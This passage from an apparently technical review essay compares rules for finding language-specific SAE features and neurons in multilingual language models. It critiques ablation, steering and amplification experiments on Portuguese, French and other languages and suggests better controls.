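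Ablating the French features affected Spanish because in layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. The score allows a feature to rank highly for two languages, as feature A shows. Parallel sentences can't prevent this, because they separate language from topic but don't separate similar languages from each other. All six layers are in the first part or the middle of a 26-layer model, where languages commonly share features. Comparing French with all the other languages together would also tend to hide the effect. If the loss rose by 0.9 on Spanish and not at all on eight other languages, the average rise would be only 0.1.

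Deng and colleagues report joint ablations for Spanish, French and Thai. They did not run the same test for Portuguese, so their results don't show how often the top Portuguese features are also Spanish ones. Spanish is the closest language to Portuguese in the set, and I expect this overlap to be at least as common as it is for French.

The extra loss on French may arise because the two features carry the same signal, although Deng and colleagues call them synergistic. In an invented example, each feature adds 4 to a signal s, and the model gives the French word a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and its English equivalent the rest. With both features present, the loss is 0.0003. Removing either one raises it to 0.018, and removing both raises it to 0.69, an increase nearly twenty times the sum of the separate increases. Either feature alone is enough for the model to choose the right language,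 so ablating only one makes it look unimportant.

If ablating one Portuguese feature changes nothing, the model may not use that feature, or it may have a second copy of the same information. Deng and colleagues generalise the finding of synergy to every language, although even in French it appeared only in some layers.

### Portuguese, Spanish and French under gated steering

The same features can also determine which tokens a steering vector is added to. Deng and colleagues found that adding their steering vectors to every token raised the loss on text in other languages, and that adding vectors in several layers at once made the steering worse. They therefore added the vector to a token only if the top two features for the language being steered away from were active on it.

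In one test the model had to continue a text in a different language, and a separate language-identification program judged whether it had. In the table, the percentage before the arrow is the success rate with a plain vector in one layer, and the percentage after it is the rate with a gated vector in three consecutive layers.

| Model | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 84.2 → 84.4 | 92.1 → 95.8 | 92.6 → 96.7 |
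| Gemma 2 9B | 76.4 → 86.1 | 82.2 → 96.2 | 85.3 → 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 → 80.0 | 85.7 → 97.0 | 86.8 → 96.1 |

With the gate, Portuguese is 10 to 17 points behind Spanish in every model. Deng and colleagues do not explain the gap. Portuguese is already 6 to 8 points behind with the plain vector, which uses no SAE features, so the choice of features can't be the whole cause. Some outputs may have been in Spanish, or in a mixture that the identification program did not accept as Portuguese. Reading the failed outputs would show fairly quickly whether this happened.

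Deng and colleagues do not specify whether "Portuguese" in their results means the language of the prompt or of the continuation, which also affects what the gap shows about Portuguese features. If it means the prompt, the gate depends on the Portuguese features, and a token gets no push when either of them is inactive. If it means the continuation, the gate depends on another language's features, and the Portuguese features do not affect the Portuguese score.

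The gate reduced the loss on other languages. In the Portuguese runs, that loss fell from 4.7 to 4.4 in Gemma 2 2B, from 4.1 to 3.2 in Gemma 2 9B and from 3.6 to 2.7 in Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining damage is hard to judge without the unsteered models' loss for comparison. The gate also lowered the success rate for some languages, such as Chinese in Gemma 2 2B, where it fell from 84.7% to 71.9%.

### SAE-LAPE: how often a feature is active

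Mean activation depends on both how often a feature is active and how strongly. A rule called SAE-LAPE uses only the frequency. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues adapted it from language activation probability entropy, a measure for neurons (Tang and colleagues, 2024). Andrylie and colleagues applied SAE-LAPE to 15 languages, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B, with SAEs for MLP outputs instead of the residual stream.

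Let p_k be the fraction of tokens in language k on which a feature is active. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives fractions q_k that add up to 1, and the entropy is

LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

Harrasse and colleagues used this kind of entropy, which here has a maximum of ln 15, or about 2.71. In the original method, the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific, even if two or three languages share them.

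SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so Andrylie and colleagues had to change the thresholds. The neuron method excludes rarely active units by setting a minimum activation probability at the 95th percentile. That minimum was 0.505 for Llama 2 70B's neurons, but it would be 0.0007 for SAE features, which excludes almost nothing. Andrylie and colleagues instead required a feature to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same two thresholds. A feature then belongs to every language in which its activation probability is at least half of its maximum, and is language-specific if only one language qualifies.

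Of about two million features in the 16 layers, 540 passed, most of them in the middle and late layers. Counting which of them are active identifies the language of a new text almost as accurately as fastText, a standard tool for the task. When a language model used the features' labels to predict where they would be active, 85% of its positive predictions were right, but it found only 64% of the active cases. Andrylie and colleagues attribute this to the labels being based on each feature's strongest examples.

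A feature in layer 7 is described as recognising "Brazil". To pass the thresholds as a Portuguese feature, it must be active in at least 98% of the Portuguese examples. Few of these can be about Brazil, since they are general sentences that also exist in other languages, so the description can't fit most of the text on which the feature is active.

Because SAE-LAPE ignores activation strength, it also keeps features that are strongly active in languages other than the one in their label. A "Turkish" feature in layer 10 is active mainly on Turkish text, but most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. A "Japanese" feature in layer 8 is strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. Deng and colleagues' score would penalise both, because strong activation in another language raises γ.

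The half-of-maximum rule is also looser than it sounds. Andrylie and colleagues give no cut-off for the entropy itself, so the thresholds alone seem to determine which features are selected. For example, a hypothetical feature might be active on 60% of Portuguese tokens and 29% of tokens in each of the other 14 languages. Only Portuguese reaches half the maximum, so the feature would count as Portuguese, although its entropy is 2.68 out of a possible 2.71.

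SAE-LAPE excludes a feature shared equally by Portuguese and Spanish, which the monolinguality score would keep for both languages. Andrylie and colleagues counted such features separately and found high overlap among the Romance languages. The rule still keeps a Portuguese feature that is active on a quarter of Spanish tokens if it is active on more than half of Portuguese tokens. The two minimum frequencies also exclude narrow features, such as one for a single verb ending, even if they are specific to Portuguese.

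This last restriction affects some languages more than others. English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, which make up the SAEs' training text, all had fewer language-specific features than the other ten languages. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be more finely divided, so each may fall below the frequency thresholds. That would match the earlier calculation, in which an SAE trained mostly on English learns one broad feature for Portuguese and many narrow ones for English.

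Script could confound both rules. Thai and Korean each have a script that no other language in either set uses, so a feature that responds only to the letters looks perfectly language-specific. Testing features on Thai written in Latin letters would help distinguish those that respond to the language from those that respond to the script. Portuguese shares its alphabet with several languages in both sets, so a feature that responds only to script is unlikely to be mistaken for a Portuguese one.

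### LangFIR: discarding features that random tokens activate

Both rules need text in many languages. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) propose a rule that needs text only in the language of interest. They noticed that many of the features most active on text in a given language, such as Portuguese, respond to punctuation, spaces or other patterns found in any language. They reasoned that nonsense text should activate those features too.

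The method pairs each of about 100 Portuguese sentences with a sequence of similar length, made of random tokens from the model's vocabulary. It lists the features that are active somewhere in at least a fraction τ of the sentences, then makes the same list for the random sequences and removes those features from the first list. For Llama 3.1 8B, Wong and colleagues set τ to 1, so a feature had to be active in every sentence. Nearly all the features on the first list were also on the second. Removing them usually left fewer than five features per language, and using more than 100 sentences hardly changed that number.

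The strongest remaining feature for each of Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese was active on its own language and almost inactive on the other languages tested. Ablating the top two features for each language, using the procedure of Deng and colleagues, clearly raised the loss in that language and hardly changed it in the others. The increases were largest in the later layers, though the late-layer increase was smaller for Chinese. The only other language in this analysis was English, so the Portuguese features were not tested on Spanish, and a feature shared by Portuguese and Spanish would have passed the same tests.

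Such a feature would also pass the selection, which uses no text from a second language. A feature that responds to well-formed sentences in any language would pass too, because it is active on Portuguese sentences and inactive on nonsense, just like a Portuguese feature. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work that used a similar contrast, between sentences and strings of non-words, to find units that respond to language in general. Their check for such features across languages covers only the strongest feature for each language, though they ablate two.

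English is again the exception. It had the fewest features, its top feature was barely active, and ablating its features changed almost nothing in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is mixed up with general concepts in the model. The random tokens could be another cause. If 30% of the vocabulary activated a particular English feature, a random sequence of 40 tokens would almost certainly contain one of those tokens, and the method would discard the feature. If only 1% activated a Portuguese feature, about a third of the random sequences would contain such a token, and the method would keep the feature. Both percentages are invented, and the argument doesn't apply to features that need several words of context. If it is right for other features, LangFIR will miss some of them for whichever language fills most of the vocabulary.

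Wong and colleagues also built steering vectors from the features and used them to make models translate English into 12 languages that the prompt did not name. They scored the results by multiplying the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a translation score based on matching word sequences. The table compares LangFIR with the plain difference between two languages' average activations.

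| Model | Portuguese: LangFIR | Portuguese: plain difference | 12 languages: LangFIR | 12 languages: plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.8 | 26.1 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 38.9 | 26.6 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6 | 33.7 | 23.4 | 22.2 |

LangFIR has the higher average in all three models, but for Portuguese it does better only in Gemma 3 4B. It clearly failed on Dutch in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 2.7 against 23.7. Wong and colleagues attribute the weak cases to the quality of the SAEs and to settings that they tuned on only four languages. Removing the filter reduced the share of outputs in the right language by a factor of about 18 in Llama 3.1 8B.

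They also tested the gated vectors of Deng and colleagues, in one layer instead of three. The gated vectors averaged 22.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 9.0 and 10.8 in the two Gemma models, well below the plain vector. The gate may have worked less well because the model was translating from English, so the gate depended on English features, which Deng and colleagues had left out of their own tests.

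### The same features under all three rules

The rules disagree most about features that fall between "Portuguese only" and "every language". This table applies them to five invented cases.

| Feature active on | Monolinguality score | SAE-LAPE | LangFIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese and Spanish equally | Keeps it for both | Excludes it as shared | Keeps it for both |
| 60% of Portuguese tokens and 25% of Spanish tokens, equally strongly | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
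| Well-formed sentences in all languages equally | Excludes it | Excludes it | Keeps it |
| One rare Portuguese verb form | Ranks it low | Excludes it | Excludes it |
| Portuguese often but weakly, Bulgarian rarely but very strongly | Ranks it low | Keeps it | Keeps it |

All three rules keep the feature in the second row, the case that matters most for Portuguese. A researcher could ablate this feature, see the loss rise on Portuguese, and miss the effect on Spanish unless they also tested Spanish separately.

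The rules also all select features by when the features are active, and features selected this way need not control what the model writes, as the Swedish and Nynorsk features in Gemma 3 4B showed. No change of threshold would fix this. Qian and Scherrer also point out that work on SAE features cannot detect anything the SAE fails to reconstruct, so every rule of this kind may miss part of a model's language signal.

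### What loss on parallel sentences leaves out

Ablation tests are meant to make up for this weakness, but Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues measure only the loss on translated sentences. If ablating a Portuguese feature leaves the loss on English sentences unchanged, the model predicts ordinary English prose as well as before, on average. It could still have become worse at arithmetic, following instructions or translating from German, and the test would not show this because its sentences require none of these skills.

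Averaging makes such changes hard to see even when the text involves reasoning. In a worked solution of 500 tokens, most tokens are easy to predict from the words before them, and a single digit may decide whether the answer is right. If the loss on that digit rises from 0.1 to 3, the model will usually get the answer wrong, but the average loss rises by less than 0.006. The loss is also measured on a finished text, so the model always reads correct earlier steps. When the model writes its own solution, one mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

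Andrylie and colleagues measured both loss and task performance, and the results differ. They suppressed one language's features in all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They report that perplexity rose mainly in that language, with limited effects on others. They then tested the model on XWinograd, a set of two-choice questions about what a pronoun refers to. The table shows the model's accuracy with the Portuguese features suppressed.

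| Language of the questions | No intervention | Suppressed in all layers | Suppressed in layers 3–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| English | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| French | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Russian | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Japanese | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Suppressing the features labelled "Portuguese" in all layers lowered English accuracy by 30 points, to about the level of guessing. This was a larger drop than in Portuguese, and the label gives no reason to expect it. Some of the damage may be hard to see in the perplexity results. They are shown as a colour map with a scale that runs up to 1,000, but the model's normal perplexity in English is about 40, so a rise large enough to matter in English could still look pale.

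The experiment doesn't prove that the Portuguese features have a role in English reasoning. "Suppressing" here means subtracting a fifth of each feature's maximum activation at every token, whether or not the feature is active. On English text, where these features are mostly inactive, this pushes the model's vectors in unusual directions in every layer. By the definitions used so far, this is steering with a negative α, which is much harsher than setting an activation to zero.

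Suppressing the features in layers 3 to 13 did little harm in most languages. Andrylie and colleagues call the changes negligible, although accuracy on the Portuguese questions fell by 6 points, a change in the direction one would expect from the label. They conclude that language-specific features do not reliably affect task performance.

Suppressing the French features in all layers left English accuracy at 0.81 and French accuracy unchanged. So this type of intervention does not always lower English accuracy, but French also had fewer features than Portuguese, so the total change to the activations was probably smaller. To separate the two explanations, one could subtract as many randomly chosen features as there were Portuguese features, at the same strength and in the same layers, and repeat the English questions. If accuracy fell just as far, the size of the change would explain the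 drop, and we would learn little about Portuguese from it.

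## Suppressing French, and switching language neurons off and up

A feature labelled "French" could help a model read French, write French, or both, and a rise in loss on French text does not show which. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 workshop study of Gemma 3, suppresses features for single languages and separately measures how well the model still produces, understands and translates the language. Ablating one French feature suppressed French output but left the model's comprehension of French intact, along with its score on MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

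### Writing French without the French feature

The result fits a feature that prepares output in French, and is evidence against the model needing that feature to read French. The steady comprehension score is informative because the fall in production shows that the ablation was strong enough to change the model's behaviour on French.

Qian and Scherrer found that Gemma 3 4B settles the content of an answer several layers before the specific target language, so suppressing French could plausibly have a narrow effect on output. They failed to switch the language with SAE features, but that does not rule out such an effect. They intervened on a single token and were trying to produce a particular language, while suppressing French only requires the model to write in something other than French.

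The workshop study concludes more broadly that interventions on SAE features are shallow because they bias a model's output but leave its stored knowledge unchanged. Machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget a class or concept, offers a parallel. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that many unlearning methods succeed mainly because the last layer's features no longer match the classifier. The hidden features still separate the supposedly forgotten classes, and simple fine-tuning can restore the erased concepts.

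Gemma 3's comprehension could have survived for other reasons, though. The model may have a second French feature with the same function, as Gemma 2 2B seems to have in some layers. Some of the information may also be in the part of the model's vectors that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Even at a fidelity of 0.90, by Qian and Scherrer's measure, that part is a tenth as long as the vector.

Comprehension may also be the easier of the two tests. A model that only partly understands a French passage can often still pick the right answer from four, but to write French it has to choose the right language at every token. The case for two separate mechanisms would be much stronger if another intervention left the model able to write fluent French but unable to understand it. Translation could provide further evidence, since ablating a feature that only affects output should harm English-to-French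 translation far more than French-to-English.

### What an MMLU score can miss

An unchanged MMLU score can be weak evidence that ablating the French feature is harmless on English text. If "ablating" means setting the feature's activation to zero, the score may show only that the feature is inactive on English questions. Directional ablation changes the vectors on English text, so an unchanged score would then be stronger evidence that the change is harmless there.

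MMLU also averages over about 14,000 questions. If the model lost 20 points on a single subject with 100 questions, the overall score would fall by only about 0.14 points, too little to notice. Because the model only has to choose one of four options, the score is weak evidence of whether it can write a long solution, keep to Spanish or translate from German. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, ablating just one feature lowered translation scores by about 8 to 15 chrF++ points.

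A broader test of the French feature would include Spanish and Italian output, German-to-English translation, worked arithmetic and English questions about France. Researchers studying language neurons have tried a wider range of tasks, but with less precise interventions.

### Language neurons since 2024

Most of this work builds on experiments that two teams published in 2024. Tang and colleagues selected neurons with LAPE, an entropy measure that Andrylie and colleagues later adapted for SAE features. They showed that switching off a language's neurons made models worse in that language. Kojima and colleagues selected neurons by how precisely their activity distinguished one language from the rest, and found that changing a small number of them could control the output language. Both teams found these neurons mostly in the first and last layers.

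The early experiments mainly measured the quality and language of generated text. But if the neurons held a language's abilities, strengthening them might also make a model better at tasks in a language it handles poorly. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*.

They trained each model on English examples of a task, then tested it in another language, such as Vietnamese. During the test, they replaced each Vietnamese neuron's activation with a fixed value. To strengthen a neuron, they used the mean or the 90th percentile of its activations on Vietnamese Wikipedia. To weaken it, they used zero or the 10th percentile.

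One task was XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was XQuAD, in which the model extracts the answer to a question from a passage. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with neurons selected by LAPE. XNLI scores are accuracies, and XQuAD scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Test | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
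|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 73.5 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 43.2 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 64.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 49.9 | 62.8 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 77.5 | 62.8 | 56.1 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Strengthening the neurons raised scores by at most 1.4 points here, and it lowered them considerably in Chinese. Training the neurons did not help either. Llama 3.1 scored 80.1% or 80.2% on Vietnamese XNLI whether Mondal and colleagues trained the English neurons, the Vietnamese neurons or both, and 80.1% when they trained ten random neurons per layer instead. They also trained the attention layers each time, which probably had most of the effect.

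The harm in Chinese is surprising because the substituted values came from Chinese text. With the neurons fixed at their Chinese means, the share of exactly correct answers in Llama 3.1 fell from 56% to 10%, much more than F1 did. In Mistral Nemo, the share fell from 47% to 24%, while F1 only fell from 74.9 to 74.0. The models apparently still found the right part of the passage but often started or ended the answer in the wrong place.

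Mondal and colleagues attribute such losses to polysemantic neurons: a language neuron also carries information that the task needs, and fixing its value erases that information. The experiment with the mean supports this explanation better than the one with zero, because it keeps each neuron at its usual level for Chinese and removes only the variation from token to token. A neuron that only marked text as Chinese should lose little information.

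But the lost variation may still relate to Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces, so the model must know where a word ends to extract an exact answer, and a neuron that tracks Chinese word boundaries would be correctly labeled a Chinese neuron. Hindi and Vietnamese scores barely changed when the mean replaced their neurons' activations, so those neurons contribute less of whatever the Chinese neurons provide.

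### Does zero switch a neuron off?

Mondal and colleagues also conclude that setting language neurons to zero does little harm to task performance, although it clearly raises perplexity. Their XNLI results support this, with no drop above 1.6 points in either model. Their XQuAD results support it only when neurons are chosen by a rule based on the 90th percentile of activations. Zeroing neurons chosen by LAPE lowered F1 by 4 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 and by 15 to 30 in Mistral Nemo.

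They suggest that zero may not really be "off" for a neuron, and their measurements support this. Activations in these models can be negative. On Vietnamese text in Llama 3.1, the mean activation was −0.26 and the 75th percentile was −0.05, so setting a typical neuron to zero raises its activation. LAPE favours neurons that are often positive in the target language, and setting those to zero lowers their activation. This could explain why setting them to zero did more damage. For the neurons chosen by the second rule, setting activations to the 10th percentile did far more damage than setting them to zero, cutting Mistral Nemo's F1 scores from between 67 and 75 to between 7 and 17.

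Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*. They gave Gemma 2 2B incomplete Indonesian sentences and compared the probabilities of the right answer in Indonesian and in another language. Setting the model's English neurons to zero made the English answer more likely relative to the Indonesian one in every case. Setting them to their 10th percentile did so in only 10% of cases. For Portuguese neurons, the figures were 77% and 9%. These neurons' activations are probably below zero most of the time on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero would usually raise them. Setting Tamil neurons to zero never made the Tamil answer relatively more likely.

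*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over the other languages. It also selects neurons by comparing their full range of activations in each language, including negative values. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the English neurons selected this way raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47. Replacing the English neurons chosen by LAPE did no measurable damage.

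An SAE feature's activation is never negative, so zero does mean "off", but setting a feature to zero may still be too weak to change behaviour. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that setting features to zero was ineffective in Gemma models and that the activations had to be pushed below zero. A null result can therefore mean that the intervention was too weak, for features as well as neurons.

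### Amplifying one language's neurons and testing another

Rahmanisa and colleagues extended the work to 18 languages and six models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 families. They chose neurons with LAPE, averaged each neuron's activation over every sentence in its language, and fixed the neuron at the highest of these averages. Unlike Mondal and colleagues, they also ran the tasks in one language while changing another language's neurons, which is a more direct way to look for effects the label does not predict.

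Three tests measured knowledge and reasoning. Include-lite consists of four-option exam questions, many about regional knowledge. XWinograd is the pronoun test, and XCOPA requires choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points. "Own" means the neurons and the questions belonged to the same language.

| Model | Include-lite: own | Include-lite: other | XWinograd: own | XWinograd: other | XCOPA: own | XCOPA: other |
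|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.16 | −0.36 | +0.17 | −3.38 | −0.04 | −1.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.26 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −7.19 | −0.22 | −5.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.25 | −1.03 | +0.15 | −3.38 | +0.07 | −1.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.87 | −0.77 | +0.29 | −5.46 | +0.13 | −2.24 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | +1.02 | +0.54 | −0.76 | −6.83 | −0.18 | −3.18 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | +0.38 | −0.11 | +1.27 | −6.71 | −0.44 | −5.49 |

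Amplifying a language's own neurons changed performance little on average, though individual languages gained up to 10%. Portuguese and Japanese improved slightly on XWinograd in most models, and Quechua, Estonian, Swahili and Tamil gained on XCOPA, especially in the SeaLLMs models. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy on XWinograd and XCOPA in every model, and the larger model in each family lost more accuracy on XCOPA. On XCOPA, amplifying the neurons for Italian, Indonesian, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese harmed performance in other languages more than in their own.

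The size of the side effect depended heavily on the test. In Qwen2.5 7B, amplifying other languages' neurons lowered scores by 7.2 points on XWinograd but only 0.2 on Include-lite. Ablating the French feature in Gemma 3 showed no harm on MMLU, which, like Include-lite, consists of four-option exam questions. Ablating one feature is very different from amplifying many neurons, but the similarity between the tests is a good reason to test the French ablation on XWinograd too.

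The labels may explain some of these losses. An "Italian" neuron at full strength should make Italian output more likely, and a model pushed towards Italian may well find Turkish sentences harder to compare. But a language label gives no particular reason to expect mistakes about pronouns, and English neurons lowered XWinograd accuracy across the models. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that these neurons may take part in reasoning. The size of the intervention is a simpler explanation, as it may be for the Portuguese features in Llama 3.2 1B.

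### More Portuguese, but not better translation

The translation results separate the choice of language from the quality of the translation. Rahmanisa and colleagues asked the models to translate from English, either naming the target language in the prompt or writing only "the target language". The table shows BLEU scores for Portuguese before and after amplifying the Portuguese neurons.

| Model | Portuguese named | Language not named |
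|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.0 → 14.4 | 0.6 → 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 → 35.5 | 1.3 → 25.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25.1 → 22.7 | 0.6 → 10.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.8 → 43.0 | 0.4 → 12.9 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | 12.2 → 12.6 | 1.5 → 16.8 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | 31.0 → 31.2 | 0.6 → 19.1 |

Turning up a language's neurons indicates which language to write when the prompt does not name it, but gives no benefit or does slight harm when the prompt does. Gemma 2 9B also translates far better when the prompt names Portuguese than when only the neurons indicate it. The neurons seem to influence which language the model writes, much like the French feature in Gemma 3, without improving its ability to translate.

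Other languages show similar results, with some exceptions. When the prompt named the target language, amplification lowered Gemma 2 9B's score by 4.2 points in French and 6.0 in Turkish, but raised Qwen2.5 7B's Turkish score by 4.7. Low-resource languages such as Quechua gained very little even when the prompt did not name the language, and most of their scores started close to zero.

Amplifying one language's neurons sometimes improved results in another language. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, amplifying the French or Italian neurons raised the BLEU score for Portuguese when the prompt did not name it. The three languages share some neurons, so this also activated part of the Portuguese set. BLEU may exaggerate the benefit, because the three languages have many words in common. Counting how many outputs were actually in Portuguese would settle this. Changes in perplexity did not simply depend on how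 similar the languages were. In Gemma 2 9B, amplifying French neurons lowered perplexity on English text, but amplifying Indonesian neurons did not lower it on Malay text, nor did amplifying Malay neurons lower it on Indonesian text.

### Are SAE features cleaner than neurons?

In the results so far, changing SAE features seems to have fewer side effects than changing language neurons. Ablating one French feature left comprehension and MMLU intact, while changing language neurons disturbed question answering and reasoning. But the experiments also differ in the size of the change. LAPE selects 4,587 neurons for seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B, and the neuron experiments overwrite all of a language's neurons together. A fair comparison would change the model's vectors by the same amount with each kind of unit.

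The choice of tests matters at least as much. When Andrylie and colleagues tested SAE features on XWinograd, suppressing the Portuguese features in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B lowered the English score by 30 points. This result makes SAE features look worse than neurons do in any of the XWinograd averages. Neurons can look language-specific when researchers choose them carefully. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, replacing the selected neurons raised the loss mainly in their own language. Scores on a reading test and on grade-school mathematics also fell in that language and barely changed in others.

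Some of the messy results that researchers blame on neurons may come from how they choose the neurons. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that a neuron can be more active for a language without the model needing it for that language, so they select neurons by relevance to the output instead. In tests on English, Chinese and Vietnamese, masking these neurons harmed the target language most and had little effect on the others, a pattern they call "language-selective but non-exclusive". According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), neurons chosen by LAPE scored near zero on Le and Li's measure of language specificity under direct intervention. SAE features could have the same weakness, since the usual rules also choose them by activity.

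Better selection does not always find neurons specific to one language. With the distribution-based rule, 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B were shared with at least one other language. Replacing the 232 neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. A researcher who labelled these neurons "Chinese" and tested them only on Chinese and English would have missed the damage to Japanese, which was about three quarters as large as the damage to Chinese.

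SAE features may still be cleaner than neurons, because SAE training favours sparse activity and nothing does the same for neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues compare the two in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when a neuron or feature has the same distribution of activations on two concepts and largest when the distributions do not overlap. Applied to language and task together, such a measure could show whether a French neuron's activations also differ between questions and statements. Testing whether the model uses that difference would take an intervention.

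### Testing the polysemanticity explanation

Mondal and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity in the other languages. On XNLI and XQuAD, however, they changed a language's neurons only while testing that language, so the task results cannot distinguish a neuron with two functions from one with a single, complicated function in Chinese. Asking the XQuAD questions in English, with each Chinese neuron fixed at its mean activation on English text, would help distinguish them. If the English answers got worse, the variation in those neurons' activations would have to matter for something other than Chinese.

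Another test would remove the language signal but keep the rest of the neuron's variation. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on Chinese text and 0 on other languages, and has an activation of 5 on one Chinese token. Replacing that activation with the average for other languages gives 0, which erases the variation too. Subtracting the difference between the averages gives 3, which keeps the variation because the neuron's new average on Chinese text is 0. If polysemanticity causes the damage, subtraction should harm question answering much less than replacement. If both do the same harm, question answering probably depends on the language signal itself.

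The same comparison could be run between the French feature in Gemma 3 and a set of French neurons in the same model, with changes of the same size. XWinograd and XQuAD would be better tests than MMLU, because damage from language units has already shown up on both. The questions should be in French, English and Spanish. If the neurons lowered the English scores and the feature did not, the view that SAE features separate languages more cleanly than neurons would be justified, at least for French.

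## Making a model answer in another language

Suppressing a French feature makes a model write less French, so turning the feature up on an English prompt should make the model continue in French. Several teams have done this, sometimes by adding a single direction to the residual stream. The label "French" gives us reason to expect a change of language, but not answers worse than the model normally writes in French. Any such drop in quality would be an effect the label doesn't predict.

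### One feature at a time in Gemma 2

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B from English into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. For each language, they ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the models and looked in every layer for the SAE features whose activation differed most between the English and the translation. They found better features by comparing activations on the last token of each sentence than by averaging over all tokens. They kept the top three features per layer, tried each one alone and reported the best.

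The steering strength was the average difference in the feature's activation between the two languages. For example, if a feature averages 60 at the end of Spanish sentences and 0 at the end of English ones, the strength is 60.

In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, steering into Spanish and French worked best in layers 29 to 36. Results for Chinese and Japanese varied more but were good at similar depths, and steering in the early layers had almost no effect. Qian and Scherrer also found that Gemma 3 4B settles on a specific target language in its late layers.

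The test used 500 English prompts, including unfinished sentences such as "Artificial intelligence is important because". For comparison, Chou and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B the same prompts, preceded by a request to write in the target language. They checked the language of each output with a language-identification program. To check the meaning, they measured the similarity between prompt and output with LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, even across languages. Outputs in the wrong language scored 0.

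| Gemma 2 9B | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, steered | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Right language, prompted | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Similarity, steered | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.395 |
| Similarity, prompted | 0.277 | 0.444 | 0.595 | 0.477 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that steering can preserve meaning about as well as generating a second English output from the same prompt. Two unsteered English outputs had a similarity of 0.456 to each other, close to the steered scores. But the steered scores measure the similarity between an output and its prompt, so the right baseline would be the similarity between a prompt and its unsteered continuation, which they do not report.

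Outputs in the wrong language count as zero, so dividing each similarity by the share of outputs in the right language gives the average among the successes, provided both figures come from the same outputs. That average is 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for prompting, so the prompted model stayed much closer to the prompt when it did switch language. Its answers were not necessarily better, because an instruction-tuned model may translate the unfinished sentence instead of continuing it, and a translation would score very high.

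Some of the published samples are fluent and relevant, but others drift into different topics or kinds of text. When steered into Chinese, a model continued "Replication in experiments ensures" as a multiple-choice exam question, followed by another about equipment at a wind farm. A Japanese continuation about inflation turned into something like a dictionary entry for the word "influence". Perhaps these features also favour kinds of text that are common on Chinese or Japanese web pages, which would be an effect their labels don't predict. A few samples can't establish this, especially since unsteered base models drift too.

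### Translation in three models

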